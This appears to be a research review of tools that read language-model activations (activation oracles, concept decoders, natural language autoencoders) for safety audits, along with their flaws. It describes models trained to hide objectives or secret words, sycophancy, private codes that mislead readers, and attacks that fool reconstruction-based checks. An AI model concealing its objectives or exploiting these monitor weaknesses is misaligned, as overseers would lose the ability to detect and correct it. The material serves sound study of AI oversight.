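The researchers designed one test to make text inversion useless. They wrote 25 pairs of problems, each with a complete version and a version missing a necessary fact. In one pair, the complete version gave a swimming pool's length and width, and the other gave only its floor area. They collected 54 fragments, such as "That means we only need to", that appeared in the target's reasoning on both versions of a problem. The words were identical but the preceding problem was different, so any difference in the oracle's answers would have to come from the activations. The oracle gave the same verdict for both versions in 53 of the 54 cases. It never identified the missing fact, and when nothing was missing, it still reported a missing fact 59% of the time.

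This result is hard to interpret because the target may not have detected the gap either, in which case its activations would not encode the gap and the oracle could not have read it from them. The arithmetic test has a similar weakness, since a model that writes a long number piece by piece may not have computed all of it in advance.

The test for sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with the user, has a better comparison. The researchers used moral dilemmas on which the target changed its answer after the user expressed a preference and justified the new answer without mentioning the user. Given the whole response, the oracle distinguished these cases from ordinary ones with an AUROC of 0.60, where 0.5 is chance. A probe on the same activations reached 0.77, but this score is probably inflated because the researchers measured it on the probe's training data. The oracle's score comes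 from only ten prompts of each kind.

The oracle did somewhat better at explaining why a model was about to abandon a line of reasoning. About 10% of its answers were correct and specific. After the researchers removed the cases that a language model could solve from the preceding text alone, about 5% remained, or roughly 100 of 2,300. They also edited 15 pieces of reasoning so that the target model backtracked for a new reason while the words at the probed position stayed the same. Whenever the oracle correctly updated its answer, it repeated a keyword from just before that position. In one case, the target model was checking that 17 × 23 = 391, and the edit replaced an algebraic check with a check of the last digit. The oracle mentioned the digit, which the text immediately before the probed words had also mentioned.

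The oracle had a few successes. When the researchers steered the target with a small "pirate" vector, the oracle detected the change while the target's text still looked almost normal. It also correctly answered 66% of four-option questions about backtracking, against 47% for a language model given only the words at the probed position, but there were only 15 questions, so the lead was about three answers.

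The researchers also asked about topics that Qwen models censor, such as the 1989 Tiananmen Square protests. The oracle's answers sometimes revealed more without activations than with them. The oracle started as a copy of Qwen, so the censored facts were already in its weights, and its training as an oracle seems to have loosened the censorship. A version of the study for a machine-learning conference, *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks*, recommends that every future evaluation include tasks on which text inversion cannot help and a run without activations.

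### Better training and fairer scoring

*Building Better Activation Oracles* (Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues, 2026) argues that poor training data caused some of these failures and the way the tests were scored caused others. Karvonen and Nanda also took part in this work, so it is an effort to repair the method by some of the researchers already involved.

Their main complaint about the LatentQA dataset is that its questions are about details of a complicated prompt that the activations often don't contain, which rewards guessing. To write new questions, they gave a language model the target model's written reasoning and asked it to split the text in two. The oracle receives activations from the first part and answers a question about the second. The question should be hard to answer from the earlier *text* but plausibly answerable from its activations. For example, if the target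 is about to notice an arithmetic slip, its activations might reflect this before its words do.

They also took activations from five neighbouring layers instead of one, trained context prediction on text the target had written, and doubled the strength of the injected activation. To measure the effect, they built AObench, a set of eleven tests on which guessing earns zero. One test checks whether the oracle's answers differ when it receives activations from identical words in different contexts.

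The average score rose from 0.244 to 0.435, and the new questions alone raised it to 0.310. A combined score for avoiding invention rose from 68.8% to 84.6%. Specificity rose from 0.076 to 0.205, a large relative gain but still a low score. The judges were language models, and Bauer and colleagues warn that these models' verdicts on open-ended answers are noisy.

On sycophancy, they found that the original oracle had an accuracy of 0.50 but an AUROC of 0.83. This can happen if an oracle nearly always answers "no". For example, an oracle that gives "yes" a probability of 30% for sycophantic responses and 10% for the others will answer "no" every time and be right half the time, even though its probabilities separate the two groups perfectly. Bauer and colleagues attribute the earlier, near-chance results largely to this bias toward "no". The bias could fully explain the AUROC of 0.60 that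 Jakkli and colleagues reported if they calculated it from only the yes/no answers, but not if they used the probabilities.

*A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) takes a similar precaution when asking an oracle whether a model believes it is being evaluated or deployed. It compares the scores for the words "evaluation" and "deployment" and averages over both orders of the question, so that a preference for the option mentioned last cancels out.

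Giving the oracle more activations also helps. On a scale of 1 to 5, the original oracle's explanations of backtracking averaged 1.26 with one activation and 2.10 with fifty, which is still poor. With twenty activations, the oracle scored about the same as a plain copy of the target that read the full text, and it scored higher only with more.

Another remedy is to ask the same question several times. On the Taboo task, single answers were right 46.6% of the time. When Bauer and colleagues kept only the cases where at least eight of ten answers agreed, 94.3% were right, but only 19.4% of the cases remained. An auditor who wants a few reliable leads might accept that. Requiring agreement removes guesses that vary between attempts, but not a consistent bias, such as answering 10 or 12 to every sum.

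It is still unclear whether the improved oracles need the activations. Bauer and colleagues trained a comparison model on the same questions with the preceding text in place of the activations, and it performed about as well. They ran this comparison only once and don't regard it as strong evidence. If the result held up, an oracle could still help establish *where* information is encoded, but a monitor that reads the text would be just as good at raising an alarm. They also found that an oracle trained on a narrow task could match a linear probe but never clearly beat it. The case for oracles therefore rests on questions for which nobody has trained a probe.

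### Passing the answer through a list of concepts

*Predictive Concept Decoders* (Huang, Choi and colleagues, 2025) takes a more drastic approach, limiting what reaches the part of the decoder that writes the answer. An encoder reduces the activations to a short list of active concepts from a large learned dictionary, and a language model then answers questions using only that list. Training rewards the pair for correctly predicting the target model's behaviour. A person can inspect the list and judge whether it supports the answer, which is impossible with an activation oracle because everything between the activation and the answer consists of unreadable vectors.

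The encoder also doesn't receive the question, so a leading question can't influence the concepts it lists. An auditor who asks whether a model is hiding something gets the same list as one who asks about its tone. *Faithful Activation Verbalization* (2026) doesn't use a dictionary, but its decoder similarly turns an activation into a passage of text before anyone asks a question.

A list of concepts is a narrower channel than a vector of several thousand numbers, but it may still be wide enough for text inversion. Suppose the encoder can select any 16 concepts from a dictionary of 32,768. The number of possible lists is

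$$\binom{32768}{16} \approx 2^{196}$$

so one list can carry up to 196 bits. A token from a vocabulary of 128,000 takes about 17 bits, which means that a single list could in principle spell out eleven tokens of the input. Training for prediction might even encourage this, since nearby words are a good guide to what a model will do next. The run without activations therefore remains necessary, and so does a check that the concepts mean what their labels claim.

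A shorter list would hold less of the text, but also less of whatever an auditor hopes to find. Bauer and colleagues are more hopeful about natural language autoencoders, which are trained by reconstruction and so don't need someone to know the right answer.

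## Autoencoders that describe activations in English

In a natural language autoencoder (NLA), one language model describes an activation in English, and a second model tries to rebuild the activation from the description. Training rewards the pair when the rebuilt activation closely matches the original, so it requires no questions with known answers. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues at Anthropic introduced the method in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (2026), and Chalnev independently developed a very similar one.

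Like the encoder of a predictive concept decoder, an NLA never receives the auditor's question, so a leading question can't influence its description. But the training objective doesn't require the description to be true, or even readable. The method's value for safety therefore depends on whether a good reconstruction is evidence of a true description.

### Training on the round trip

Let $h$ be the target model's activation at one token and one layer, usually about two-thirds of the way through the model, scaled to length 1. The verbalizer is a copy of the target model. It receives a fixed prompt that asks for a description, with $h$ in place of one token's vector, and writes four or five short passages, $z$. The reconstructor is another copy, cut off after the layer that $h$ came from. It reads $z$, and a learned matrix and constant convert its last activation into a guess at $h$, written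 $AR(z)$. Training minimises the average squared error

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}\,\|h - AR(z)\|^2$$

and researchers usually report the result as the fraction of variance explained (FVE):

$$\text{FVE} = 1 - \frac{\mathcal{L}}{\mathbb{E}\,\|h - \bar h\|^2}$$

Here $\bar h$ is the average activation. If guessing the average every time gives an error of 0.60 and the reconstructor's error is 0.15, the FVE is 1 − 0.15/0.60 = 0.75.

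An untrained copy of the target model produces nonsense when used as the verbalizer, because it has never received a middle-layer activation as input. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore began with a warm start. They cut ordinary texts off at random points, recorded the target's activation at each cut, and asked Claude Opus 4.5 to read the truncated text and list the four or five features a language model would most need to predict what comes next. The verbalizer learned to produce these summaries from the activations, and the reconstructor learned the reverse, which gave an FVE of about 0.3 to 0.4. Claude never saw the activations, so its summaries are guesses about what they encode.

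The next stage is reinforcement learning. In the version for open models, the verbalizer writes several descriptions of the same activation, and each one earns the reward

$$r(h, z) = -\|h - AR(z)\|^2$$

Training then makes the descriptions with above-average rewards more likely. For example, if four descriptions lead to errors of 0.20, 0.16, 0.14 and 0.10, the average is 0.15, and the verbalizer becomes more likely to produce the last two. The reconstructor learns from the new descriptions by ordinary regression. A penalty for drifting too far from the warm-start verbalizer helps keep the text readable. In early experiments without the warm start, some verbalizers eventually wrote garbled text even as the FVE rose.

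The finished NLAs reached an FVE of 0.6 to 0.8. They take a lot of compute. Reinforcement learning for the 27-billion-parameter Gemma 3 took a day and a half on 16 H100 processors. Each description is also about 500 tokens long, so it is impractical to describe every token of a transcript longer than about 10,000 tokens.

### Copying the input

The verbalizer could do well by quoting the input, the same shortcut that affects activation oracles. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues point out that it can't quote all of it, because they trained it on texts longer than its descriptions. It still sometimes quotes whole sentences.

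The length limit is probably weaker protection than it sounds, because an activation depends heavily on the most recent words. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) trained a reconstructor to predict activations of the open model Qwen3-8B from only the last twelve tokens of the input, without a description, and it reached an FVE of 0.64. They also built an NLA that reads twelve neighbouring activations at once. Its descriptions contained an average of 11.2 consecutive tokens of the input, compared with 2.8 for the standard version.

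The same researchers provide some of the best evidence that NLAs do more than copy. They asked Qwen3-8B for the age of a blog's author, the period in which a book was written and an essay writer's native language. For almost all of the 32 question phrasings, Qwen answered more accurately from NLA descriptions of its own activations than from the text itself. Claude Opus 4.8, a much stronger model, did far better than Qwen from the text alone, so the clues were in the text. Qwen's activations seem to encode conclusions, drawn from those clues, that Qwen doesn't report when asked. But the verbalizer is a full language model, so it may have drawn some of the conclusions itself.

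### Turning a rabbit into a mouse

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested whether the content of a description affects the target model's behaviour. They gave Claude Opus 4.6 the first line of a couplet, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", which the model normally completes with a line ending in "rabbit". The NLA's description already mentioned a rabbit at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line. They then intervened as follows:

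1. They edited the description, changing "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrot" to "cheese".
2. They passed both versions through the reconstructor and subtracted the results to get $\Delta = AR(z_{\text{edited}}) - AR(z_{\text{original}})$.
3. They added this direction to the activation at the line break, with strength $\alpha$, and let the model continue:

$$h \;\rightarrow\; h + \alpha\,\|h\|\,\frac{\Delta}{\|\Delta\|}$$

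At strengths of 0.5 and above, the model stopped ending the line with "rabbit". "Mouse" and "house" became the most common endings, in roughly equal numbers. But the edit worked only about half the time, and some of the lines were odd, such as one that ended "that of a mouse in a house of a cat". Replacing the whole activation with the reconstruction of the edited description had no effect on Opus 4.6. This replacement worked consistently on the older Claude Haiku 3.5, with an NLA at the layer where earlier research had located rhyme planning.

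The experiment is good evidence that the reconstructor maps words to directions with the expected effect, but weaker evidence about the verbalizer. The vector $\Delta$ comes from two pieces of text, and a researcher who wrote both by hand might well get a similar one. Adding $\Delta$ might also make the word "mouse" more likely without changing any plan.

To rule out this last possibility, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested a case where the edited word was not part of the answer. The user asked for an odd number, but the system prompt rewarded even ones, and the model almost always gave an even number. They changed "reward" to "penalty" in the description, and the resulting vector made odd answers more common than a random vector did. They conclude that the description captured the model's belief about the reward. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (Šekrst and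 Geld, 2026) offers a weaker reading, in which the vector may act like an added instruction that even numbers earn a penalty. The model would respond to such an instruction whatever the original activation represented. If so, the experiment shows that the activation influences the choice, but not that it encodes a belief.

### Hidden codes

Two models trained together could develop a private code, so that a description means something different to the reconstructor than to a reader. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested for this by paraphrasing descriptions, shuffling their bullet points and translating them into French. If the models were using a code that depended on exact wording, these changes would make the FVE fall sharply. It fell only slightly, and the drop did not grow during training.

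Denamganaï (2026), in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, found much the same with a released NLA for Qwen2.5-7B. A paraphrase by an outside model typically moved the reconstruction by 2.1% of the distance to another conversation's description. Shuffling the words moved it by 15.2%, so the reconstructor relies somewhat on word order. About one paraphrase in twenty moved the reconstruction by over 25%, and nothing in the text indicated which ones would.

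Paraphrasing may miss another kind of code, which uses false statements in plain English. Suppose the verbalizer and reconstructor use "red" to signal blue. Translating the description into French changes "red" to "rouge", but the reconstructor may still turn it into blue. Dingeto (2026), in *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, found codes like this in small NLAs trained on artificial stories, where the true content of every activation was known. In all five runs with standard training, the reconstruction depended on some false statements. A reconstructor trained separately from the verbalizer mostly ignored those statements but still responded to true ones, so the false ones were a convention of the original pair. These results show that standard training can produce such codes, but they don't establish that the released NLAs contain them.

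### Right themes, wrong details

NLA descriptions contain many false details even without a code. For a text about Korean historical records, the Opus 4.6 NLA got the subject right but named a source the text didn't mention. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had another model check such claims against the input and found that false ones were common. Their rate stayed roughly flat throughout training, while the quality of the writing declined.

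Claims about the theme of a text were true more often than names or quotations, and false claims were usually still related to the subject. Claims that recurred in the descriptions of several neighbouring tokens were also more likely to be true. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore read NLA output mainly for themes and repeated claims, and test what they find with other methods. Repeated claims can still be false, because neighbouring activations are similar and could lead the verbalizer to make the same mistake.

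These checks cover only claims about the input text, which an auditor could read directly. Auditors are more interested in what the model is planning or suspects, and there is usually nothing to compare those descriptions with. Šekrst and Geld observe that the advice to confirm findings by other means is easy to follow for ordinary behaviour but hard to follow for hidden objectives and strategic deception, where an auditor would need it most.

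### Identifying an activation without describing it

Šekrst and Geld argue that the false details result from what reconstruction measures. The reconstructor needs enough information to pick out the right activation, but not information about what the activation does. They imagine a description in which the activation responds to apologetic words, such as "sorry", and the model has chosen to break bad news gently. If the apologetic words are enough to locate the activation, the claim about bad news adds nothing to the score, and neither would a false claim that the model is estimating the reader's social class. Reconstruction therefore cannot tell these two claims apart, but changing the activation and watching the model's behaviour could.

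An experiment by Fraser-Taliente and colleagues seems to count against this argument. When they deleted single claims from descriptions, removing a true claim worsened the reconstruction more than removing a false one, although the difference was noisy. Reconstruction therefore favours truth to some extent. But removing a false claim related to the text also worsened the reconstruction more than removing an unrelated false claim. Šekrst and Geld take this to mean that claims raise the score by being close to the subject, and that true claims raise it most because they are usually the closest. The experiment also did not test any claims about what the model was doing.

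The most striking evidence for their view comes from changing the warm start. In *How robust are natural language autoencoders to initialization?*, Zhang and Turner (2026) replaced Claude's summaries with entirely implausible statements. The resulting NLA for Qwen2.5-7B reached nearly the same reconstruction accuracy as an ordinary one, although 99.3% of its statements were implausible. NLAs were more robust to milder changes, such as adding irrelevant statements. Still, an NLA can have a high FVE even when its descriptions are almost entirely wrong, and the plausibility of ordinary NLA output seems to come largely from Claude's guesses.

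### Why one false claim barely matters

Denamganaï measured how well reconstruction separates a true description from a nearly identical false one, using 40 conversations and the released NLA for Qwen2.5-7B. For each conversation, the reconstructor converted the NLA's own description and up to eight competing ones into vectors, and the test selected the description whose vector was closest to the real activation. The test is generous because a human auditor can't compare a description with the activation.

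| Competing description | How often the NLA's own description won |
|---|---|
| Description of a different conversation | 100% (320 of 320) |
| Same description with one false claim | 60.2% |
| Same description with one word swapped mechanically | 48% to 51% |

The NLA's descriptions identify their activations perfectly but hardly distinguish true claims from false ones. The 60.2% result comes from only 35 conversations and has a standard error of 6.7 percentage points, so it could be due to chance (50%). Descriptions with two or four false claims were no easier to reject.

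The geometry explains why. The reconstruction of an original description is typically about 22° away from the true activation. Changing one token moves the reconstruction by only 1.6°, and almost at right angles to the existing error. Treating the angles as sides of a right-angled triangle gives the new error:

$$\sqrt{22^2 + 1.6^2} \approx 22.06°$$

The change therefore adds about 0.06°, which is also the average increase that Denamganaï measured for descriptions with one false claim. A description of a different conversation adds almost 24°. The right angle is unsurprising, because most unrelated directions in a space of 3,584 dimensions are nearly perpendicular.

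In one conversation, the false version changed only "trademark" to "copyright". A mistake like this could mislead a lawyer, but it adds almost nothing to the reconstruction error. On average, a light paraphrase that kept every claim true added 1.78°, roughly thirty times as much as a false claim did.

Dingeto's audit of a released NLA for the same model had a similar outcome. An automated procedure changed each of 1,517 specific claims to a false alternative, and only about 2% of these changes noticeably worsened the reconstruction. The true share is probably higher, because the test detected a topic known to be in the activation only 28% of the time. The changes also had little effect because many of the details are not in the activation. Probes recovered specific facts about a third as well as the general subject. Where the activation lacks a name, the verbalizer can supply any name that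 fits, much as an image decoder picks a colour for a traffic light.

### More false claims as reconstruction improves

In *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026) trained NLAs for Qwen2.5-7B, Gemma-3-12B and Apertus-v1.5-8B, and had a language model check each claim against the source text. An index that combines unsupported claims with writing defects rose with the FVE, with correlations of 0.78, 0.96 and 0.90 for the three models. If reconstruction favoured true claims even slightly, more training should have reduced the number of false ones instead. Both quantities rise during training, so the correlations alone don't prove that better reconstruction causes the false claims.

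In the four NLAs that Anthropic released for open models, the source text contradicted or did not support between 76% and 93% of claims. This measure may overstate the errors, because the source text can't confirm statements about what the model is about to write. Despite their errors, the descriptions were still useful enough for a reader with no other information to pick the true continuation of the text from ten candidates at least 96% of the time.

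One of Lek and colleagues' examples may show how false details can help. The source text gave the singer Jonn Hart's real name as Di'Jonn Grizzell. The NLA's description suggested "Kristopher Ellis", "Scott Gellell" and "Tracy Ellzell". All three names are wrong, but two of the surnames end like the real one, which may bring the reconstruction closer to the activation.

These figures also complicate Denamganaï's result, which depends on the assumption that the NLA's original description was true. Of the claims made by the released NLA for Qwen2.5-7B, 92.6% were unsupported, the highest rate of the four. In many of the comparisons, the edit may therefore have replaced one false claim with another, and such comparisons can't show whether reconstruction favors true claims over false ones. The 60.2% could understate how well reconstruction detects falsehood, although Dingeto's audit gives little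 reason to expect that it does so well.

### Rewarding partial information

Lek and colleagues propose changing what the reconstructor has to do. Squared error has the same drawback here as in image decoding, where the best output is an average of all the possibilities. If $\mu$ is the average of all activations that fit a description, the lowest error that any prediction of length 1 can achieve is

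$$2 - 2\|\mu\|$$

Suppose an activation is equally likely to point right, left, up or down. The average is zero, so the lowest error without a description is 2. The description "horizontal" rules out up and down, but right and left also average to zero, so the lowest error is still 2. The verbalizer therefore gets no reward for a correct and useful description.

The Flow-NLA method gives the reconstructor the description and a noisy copy of the activation, from which it must remove the noise. Suppose the true activation is (1, 0), the signal and the noise have equal weight, and the noisy copy is (0.6, 0.6). Without a description, right and up are equally plausible, and the best estimate is about (0.35, 0.35), with a squared error of 0.55. With the description "horizontal", the best estimate is (0.69, 0) and the error falls to 0.10. The verbalizer's reward combines such errors over many noise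 levels, so a description that gives only partial information can now increase the reward.

| Target model | Training | Unsupported claims | Writing defects per description | Accuracy of a reader on questions about the text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | Squared error | 83.7% | 1.63 | 79.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Flow-NLA | 71.9% | 0.99 | 80.3% |
| Gemma-3-12B | Squared error | 77.8% | 1.38 | 84.2% |
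| Gemma-3-12B | Flow-NLA | 60.8% | 0.89 | 83.8% |
| Apertus-v1.5-8B | Squared error | 81.3% | 1.50 | 77.5% |
| Apertus-v1.5-8B | Flow-NLA | 72.8% | 0.75 | 78.4% |

The improvement is consistent, but well over half of the claims are still unsupported. It is also unclear why the method reduces false claims. The argument about averages explains why squared error ignores some true information but not why it tolerates false statements. The new reward doesn't check statements against the source text either, and Lek and colleagues acknowledge that it may still reward unsupported wording.

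### Rewarding facts and reading more layers

A more direct remedy is to reward true claims. Bazzani and Mossing trained NLAs for 500 steps as usual and then for another 50 with an added reward from Claude Opus 4.8, which scored each description against the source text and several continuations of it. The share of correct claims about the text rose substantially, but the descriptions became less sensitive to concepts that the researchers had injected into the target model by steering.

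Applying this reward throughout training made the descriptions vague. One source text announced a Korean-language event with Cornell gift cards as a prize. The standard NLA's description confidently placed the event at Berkeley and at Loyola University Chicago, whereas the description from the NLA trained with the reward throughout mentioned only an academic event "involving Korean language or cultural participation". Vague statements are rarely false, so a verbalizer can improve its score by making less specific claims. Applying the reward in a short final phase mostly avoided this problem. *Faithful Activation Verbalization* pursues the same goal with preference optimisation, in which a model learns from comparisons between better and worse outputs.

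A more basic limitation of factuality rewards is that the judge can't check claims about the model's inner state, so Bazzani and Mossing instructed it to neither reward nor penalize them. The reward therefore makes an NLA more accurate about the text, and would make its claims about hidden plans more accurate only if that improvement carried over to them.

Bazzani and Mossing also gave the verbalizer more input. A standard NLA receives activations from a single layer, but the secret words in some of the Taboo models were easier to decode from earlier layers. Giving the verbalizer 28 layers at once made it better at finding those words, and it did about as well or better on the other tests. Adding a learned summary of earlier activations improved its estimates of when a book was written. To reduce the computation needed for long transcripts, they averaged activations over a stretch of text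 and described the average. Averaging helped reveal invented records, which affect the activations throughout the invented passage, but it diluted the signal from the Taboo words, which are easiest to decode at a single token.

More training didn't reliably improve the descriptions. All of Bazzani and Mossing's measures improved during the first 100 steps. After that, the descriptions became worse at revealing a book's period or the methods behind unwritten mathematics, even though reconstruction kept improving. The verbalizer may have dropped this information to make room for details that reduce reconstruction error more.

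### Training the target model to be decodable

Dingeto changes the target model instead of the NLA. Earlier attempts to fix the NLA had failed. Rewarding the verbalizer for claims that the reconstruction depended on led it to merge and rearrange sentences, which raised the score without making the reconstruction depend more on individual claims. Training the target model to move its activations closer to their reconstructions was worse because it erased information that probes could previously read.

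The method that worked, called RECAP, adds simple linear probes during the target model's own training. The model has to predict text as usual, and it also has to keep certain chosen facts readable in its activations. If $\theta$ stands for the model's weights, $\phi$ for the weights of the probes and $y$ for the chosen facts, training minimises

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{text}}(\theta) + w\,\mathcal{L}_{\phi}\big(h(\theta),\, y\big)$$

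where $w$ sets the importance of readability. On the artificial stories, newly trained NLAs then stated the chosen facts correctly almost every time, and the private codes disappeared.

Dingeto also tried RECAP on Pythia-160M, a small open model. The chosen facts were whether each of 64 words had appeared in the recent text. An NLA's claims that one of these words was present were true 44% of the time for the RECAP model, compared with 6% for a control model. A separate probe could catch most of the false claims. It ranked true claims above false ones with an AUROC of 0.96, compared with 0.82 for the control. Any loss in text prediction was too small to distinguish from zero with 64 words, but it was clear with 512.

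The probe also withstood an attack that defeats the reconstruction score. An adversary replaced a true word in the description with a false one, choosing the replacement that kept the score as high as possible. This removed about 87% of the penalty the lie would otherwise have incurred. The probe reads the activation, which the adversary could not edit, and still detected the lies with an AUROC of 0.95. On the control model, the same kind of probe did no better than chance.

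The benefit covers only the chosen facts, and for other words the RECAP model was no easier to monitor than the control. Developers would therefore have to decide during training what an auditor might later want to know. They would also have to continue the extra training, because readability faded within a few hundred steps of further fine-tuning. Labels for a hidden intention would be much harder to write than labels for the presence of a word. Even a readable fact may not affect the model's behaviour, which hardly changed when Dingeto altered the chosen content in the activations.

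## Finding a planted objective and predicting ordinary behaviour

In 2026, researchers tested NLAs on two kinds of questions with known answers. NLAs helped an auditing agent find an objective that researchers had hidden in a model, but they did not help a similar agent predict how editing the prompt would change a model's ordinary behaviour.

### A model trained to please its graders

Developers often train language models with a reward model, a second network that scores answers in place of human raters. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) trained a language model to do whatever it believes reward models score highly, even when users would not want it. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing its objective. Three found it, using sparse autoencoders (SAEs), prompts designed to provoke bad behaviour, and analysis of the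 training data.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested NLAs on a variant of Claude Haiku 3.5 with the same objective. Its pretraining data included documents about a fictional University of Oxford study that lists 52 preferences supposedly shared by all reward models. Some are innocuous, such as a preference for recipes with chocolate, and some are harmful, such as an aversion to telling users to see a doctor. Further training then taught the model to act on 47 of these preferences and to conceal that it was doing so.

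In earlier work by Bricken and colleagues, AI agents could solve this puzzle with an SAE trained on the same data as the model, but failed when the SAE's training data left out the invented documents. The successful SAE may therefore have been little more than a complicated way to search for incriminating documents, and an auditor of a real model might not have those documents. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained both their NLA and SAE only on generic text.

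The auditor was an agent based on Claude Sonnet 4.6, chosen because it did not know about the original experiment. The agent could always talk to the audited model. Depending on the condition, it could also use the NLA, use the SAE or search the training data. At the end, it submitted a report naming the root cause of the model's behaviour and the individual quirks it had found.

Claude Opus 4.6 graded the reports. To win, a report had to show that the model knew of reward-model biases as a documented phenomenon, so a list of odd behaviours was not enough. Two of the researchers graded 22 reports by hand and adjusted the grading instructions until Opus agreed with them. They also added a clause giving credit for evidence from the model's internals, because the earlier instructions had undervalued it. This seems fair, but the clause could benefit only agents that had a tool for reading internals.

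### How often the auditor won

Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a summary of the research, reports that agents without access to the training data won 12% to 15% of the time with an NLA and less than 3% of the time without one, even when they had other interpretability tools. In a typical win, the agent got the model to put chocolate in a recipe, read the NLA's descriptions of the response and found a phrase such as "known reward model biases". The SAE had features for individual quirks, including one for chocolate in recipes, but none for the idea that connects them.

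A success rate of 12% is more useful than it sounds if an auditor can repeat the investigation. If ten runs were independent, the chance that at least one would find the objective is

$$1 - 0.88^{10} \approx 72\%$$

compared with at most 26% for agents without an NLA. However, about nine of the ten reports would be wrong, and nobody auditing a real model has a grader that already knows the answer.

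The NLA also raised the win rate of agents that could search all of the training data. Unexpectedly, agents that could search only the pretraining data did better than those that could search all of it, and the NLA gave them no further benefit. The agents seemed to assume that misalignment comes from the later stages of training, so they searched there whenever they could. With only the pretraining data, they often searched for "reward model" and found the Oxford documents almost immediately.

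The NLA mainly helped agents explain quirks they had already noticed, and did not significantly increase the number of quirks they found. An auditor who has noticed nothing odd might therefore get less from it.

The choice of layer also mattered. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used activations from just before the model's midpoint because earlier research had found a feature for reward-model bias there. Explanations from NLAs trained on a layer two-thirds of the way through the model, the usual depth, mentioned specific biases but not reward models. An auditor without the earlier research would probably have chosen the usual depth and missed the objective. NLAs that take activations from many layers at once might reduce this risk.

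Both halves of the NLA began as copies of the audited model, so their weights already contained the facts about the Oxford study. The verbalizer could have supplied "reward model biases" from its weights when an activation represented only chocolate. This may not matter for the audit, since the agent found the objective either way, but it makes the result weaker evidence of what the activation represented. A verbalizer that had never learned those facts would provide a better test.

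### Reusing a decoder on a fine-tuned model

Torrielli, Barmina and colleagues (2026), in *Selecting the Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders*, ran such a test with Taboo models. They fine-tuned three versions of each of four open models, one to conceal each of the words "moon", "ship" and "snow". They applied the NLAs released for the original models without training them further. The NLAs' descriptions contained the secret word at 14% to 27% of token positions.

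The comparison between secret words is more informative. The prompts contained none of the three words, and the prompts and verbalizer were the same for all three versions of a model. At these positions, the NLA named the model's own secret word 12% to 25% of the time and another version's word at most 2.8% of the time. This difference must have come from the activations, because text inversion and the verbalizer's memory would have affected all three versions equally.

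Reusing an NLA matters because developers produce many versions of a model. Auditors can also save computation by describing only some of the tokens. Torrielli and colleagues found that a simple ranking based on chat layout, such as whether a token belongs to the user's message or the reply, usually selected better tokens than measures computed from the model's activations, attention or predictions. On three of their four datasets, describing the top 5% of tokens preserved about 96% of the success rate achieved by describing them all.

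Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, gave the verbalizer the *change* that fine-tuning makes to an activation:

$$\Delta = h_{\text{fine-tuned}} - h_{\text{original}}$$

The verbalizer had never received a difference between activations during training, so the first test was whether it could handle arithmetic on activations. For analogies such as king − man + woman, 80% to 87% of descriptions named the right answer, and the subtracted word almost never appeared. With the Taboo models, descriptions of the differences revealed the secret word in most cases. The most informative positions came before the user's message, so the Taboo models did not have to generate any text.

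The NLAs also reconstructed activations from lightly fine-tuned models almost as well as those from the originals, except for the largest model, where quality fell noticeably. They were less successful with models trained on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or extreme sports. With these models, they did better than an auditor who could only talk to the model, but worse than the best existing methods for comparing two models.

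### Why a model misread a random number function

The behaviours in these tests are all artificial. *Would This Change Your Answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) instead collects strange behaviours from ordinary conversations, using an automated procedure called CHIVE. CHIVE samples 30 responses to each prompt, and an investigating agent looks for something unexpected in them. The agent then makes different edits to the prompt, samples 30 new responses after each edit and measures how often the behaviour still occurs. A separate judge checks whether the experiments support the agent's explanation.

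In one case, a user asked Gemma-3-27B to explain a script that contained the function `randomNum(max, min)`. The function multiplies a random number between 0 and 1 by `max`, rounds down and adds `min`. For `randomNum(10, 2)`, the rounded number is between 0 and 9, so the result is between 2 and 11. Gemma usually worked through these steps correctly but then gave the wrong range, 2 to 9.

| Edit to the prompt | Responses with the wrong range |
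|---|---|
| None | 87% (26 of 30) |
| Remove the rest of the script | 93% |
| Add a comment explaining what the parameters do | 73% |
| Rename the parameters `upper` and `lower` | 57% |
| Ask Gemma to look for bugs | 43% |
| Rename the parameters `range` and `offset` | 20% |
| Rename only `max` | 17% |
| Rename only `min` | 7% |
| Rename the parameters `a` and `b` | 3% (1 of 30) |

The names "max" and "min" together suggest the limits of a range, and Gemma seems to have relied on them over its own arithmetic. In the other edits, the error persisted without the rest of the script, so that code was not responsible. Gemma also still made the error 43% of the time when asked to look for a bug, so politeness about mentioning bugs does not fully explain it.

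### Predicting the effect of an edit

Karvonen and colleagues turned these experiments into a prediction test. An agent reads the conversation and a claim that a particular edit would change the behaviour's frequency by at least 30 percentage points, then estimates the probability that the claim is true. True claims come from edits that changed the frequency by at least 50 points, and false ones from edits that changed it by at most 15. For example, renaming both parameters to `a` and `b` changed the frequency by 83 points, so the claim about that edit is true.

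The baseline agent saw only the conversation and the claim. Other agents could also query an activation oracle, an NLA or an SAE up to five times. They could not edit the prompt or the activations, because that would be running the experiment or nearly so. The table gives the AUROC on 1,294 claims about Gemma.

| Information available | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Claude Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
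| Conversation only | 0.819 | 0.793 | 0.814 |
| With activation oracle | 0.810 | 0.784 | 0.810 |
| With NLA | 0.812 | 0.654 | 0.808 |
| With SAE | 0.809 | 0.746 | 0.812 |

None of the tools helped any of the agents, and the NLA made Gemini much worse. The result was the same for Qwen3-8B, and for Gemma when Opus made more queries or read more tokens. Karvonen and colleagues also had another model, Claude Fable 5, optimise the prompts and settings for each tool overnight, but this didn't help.

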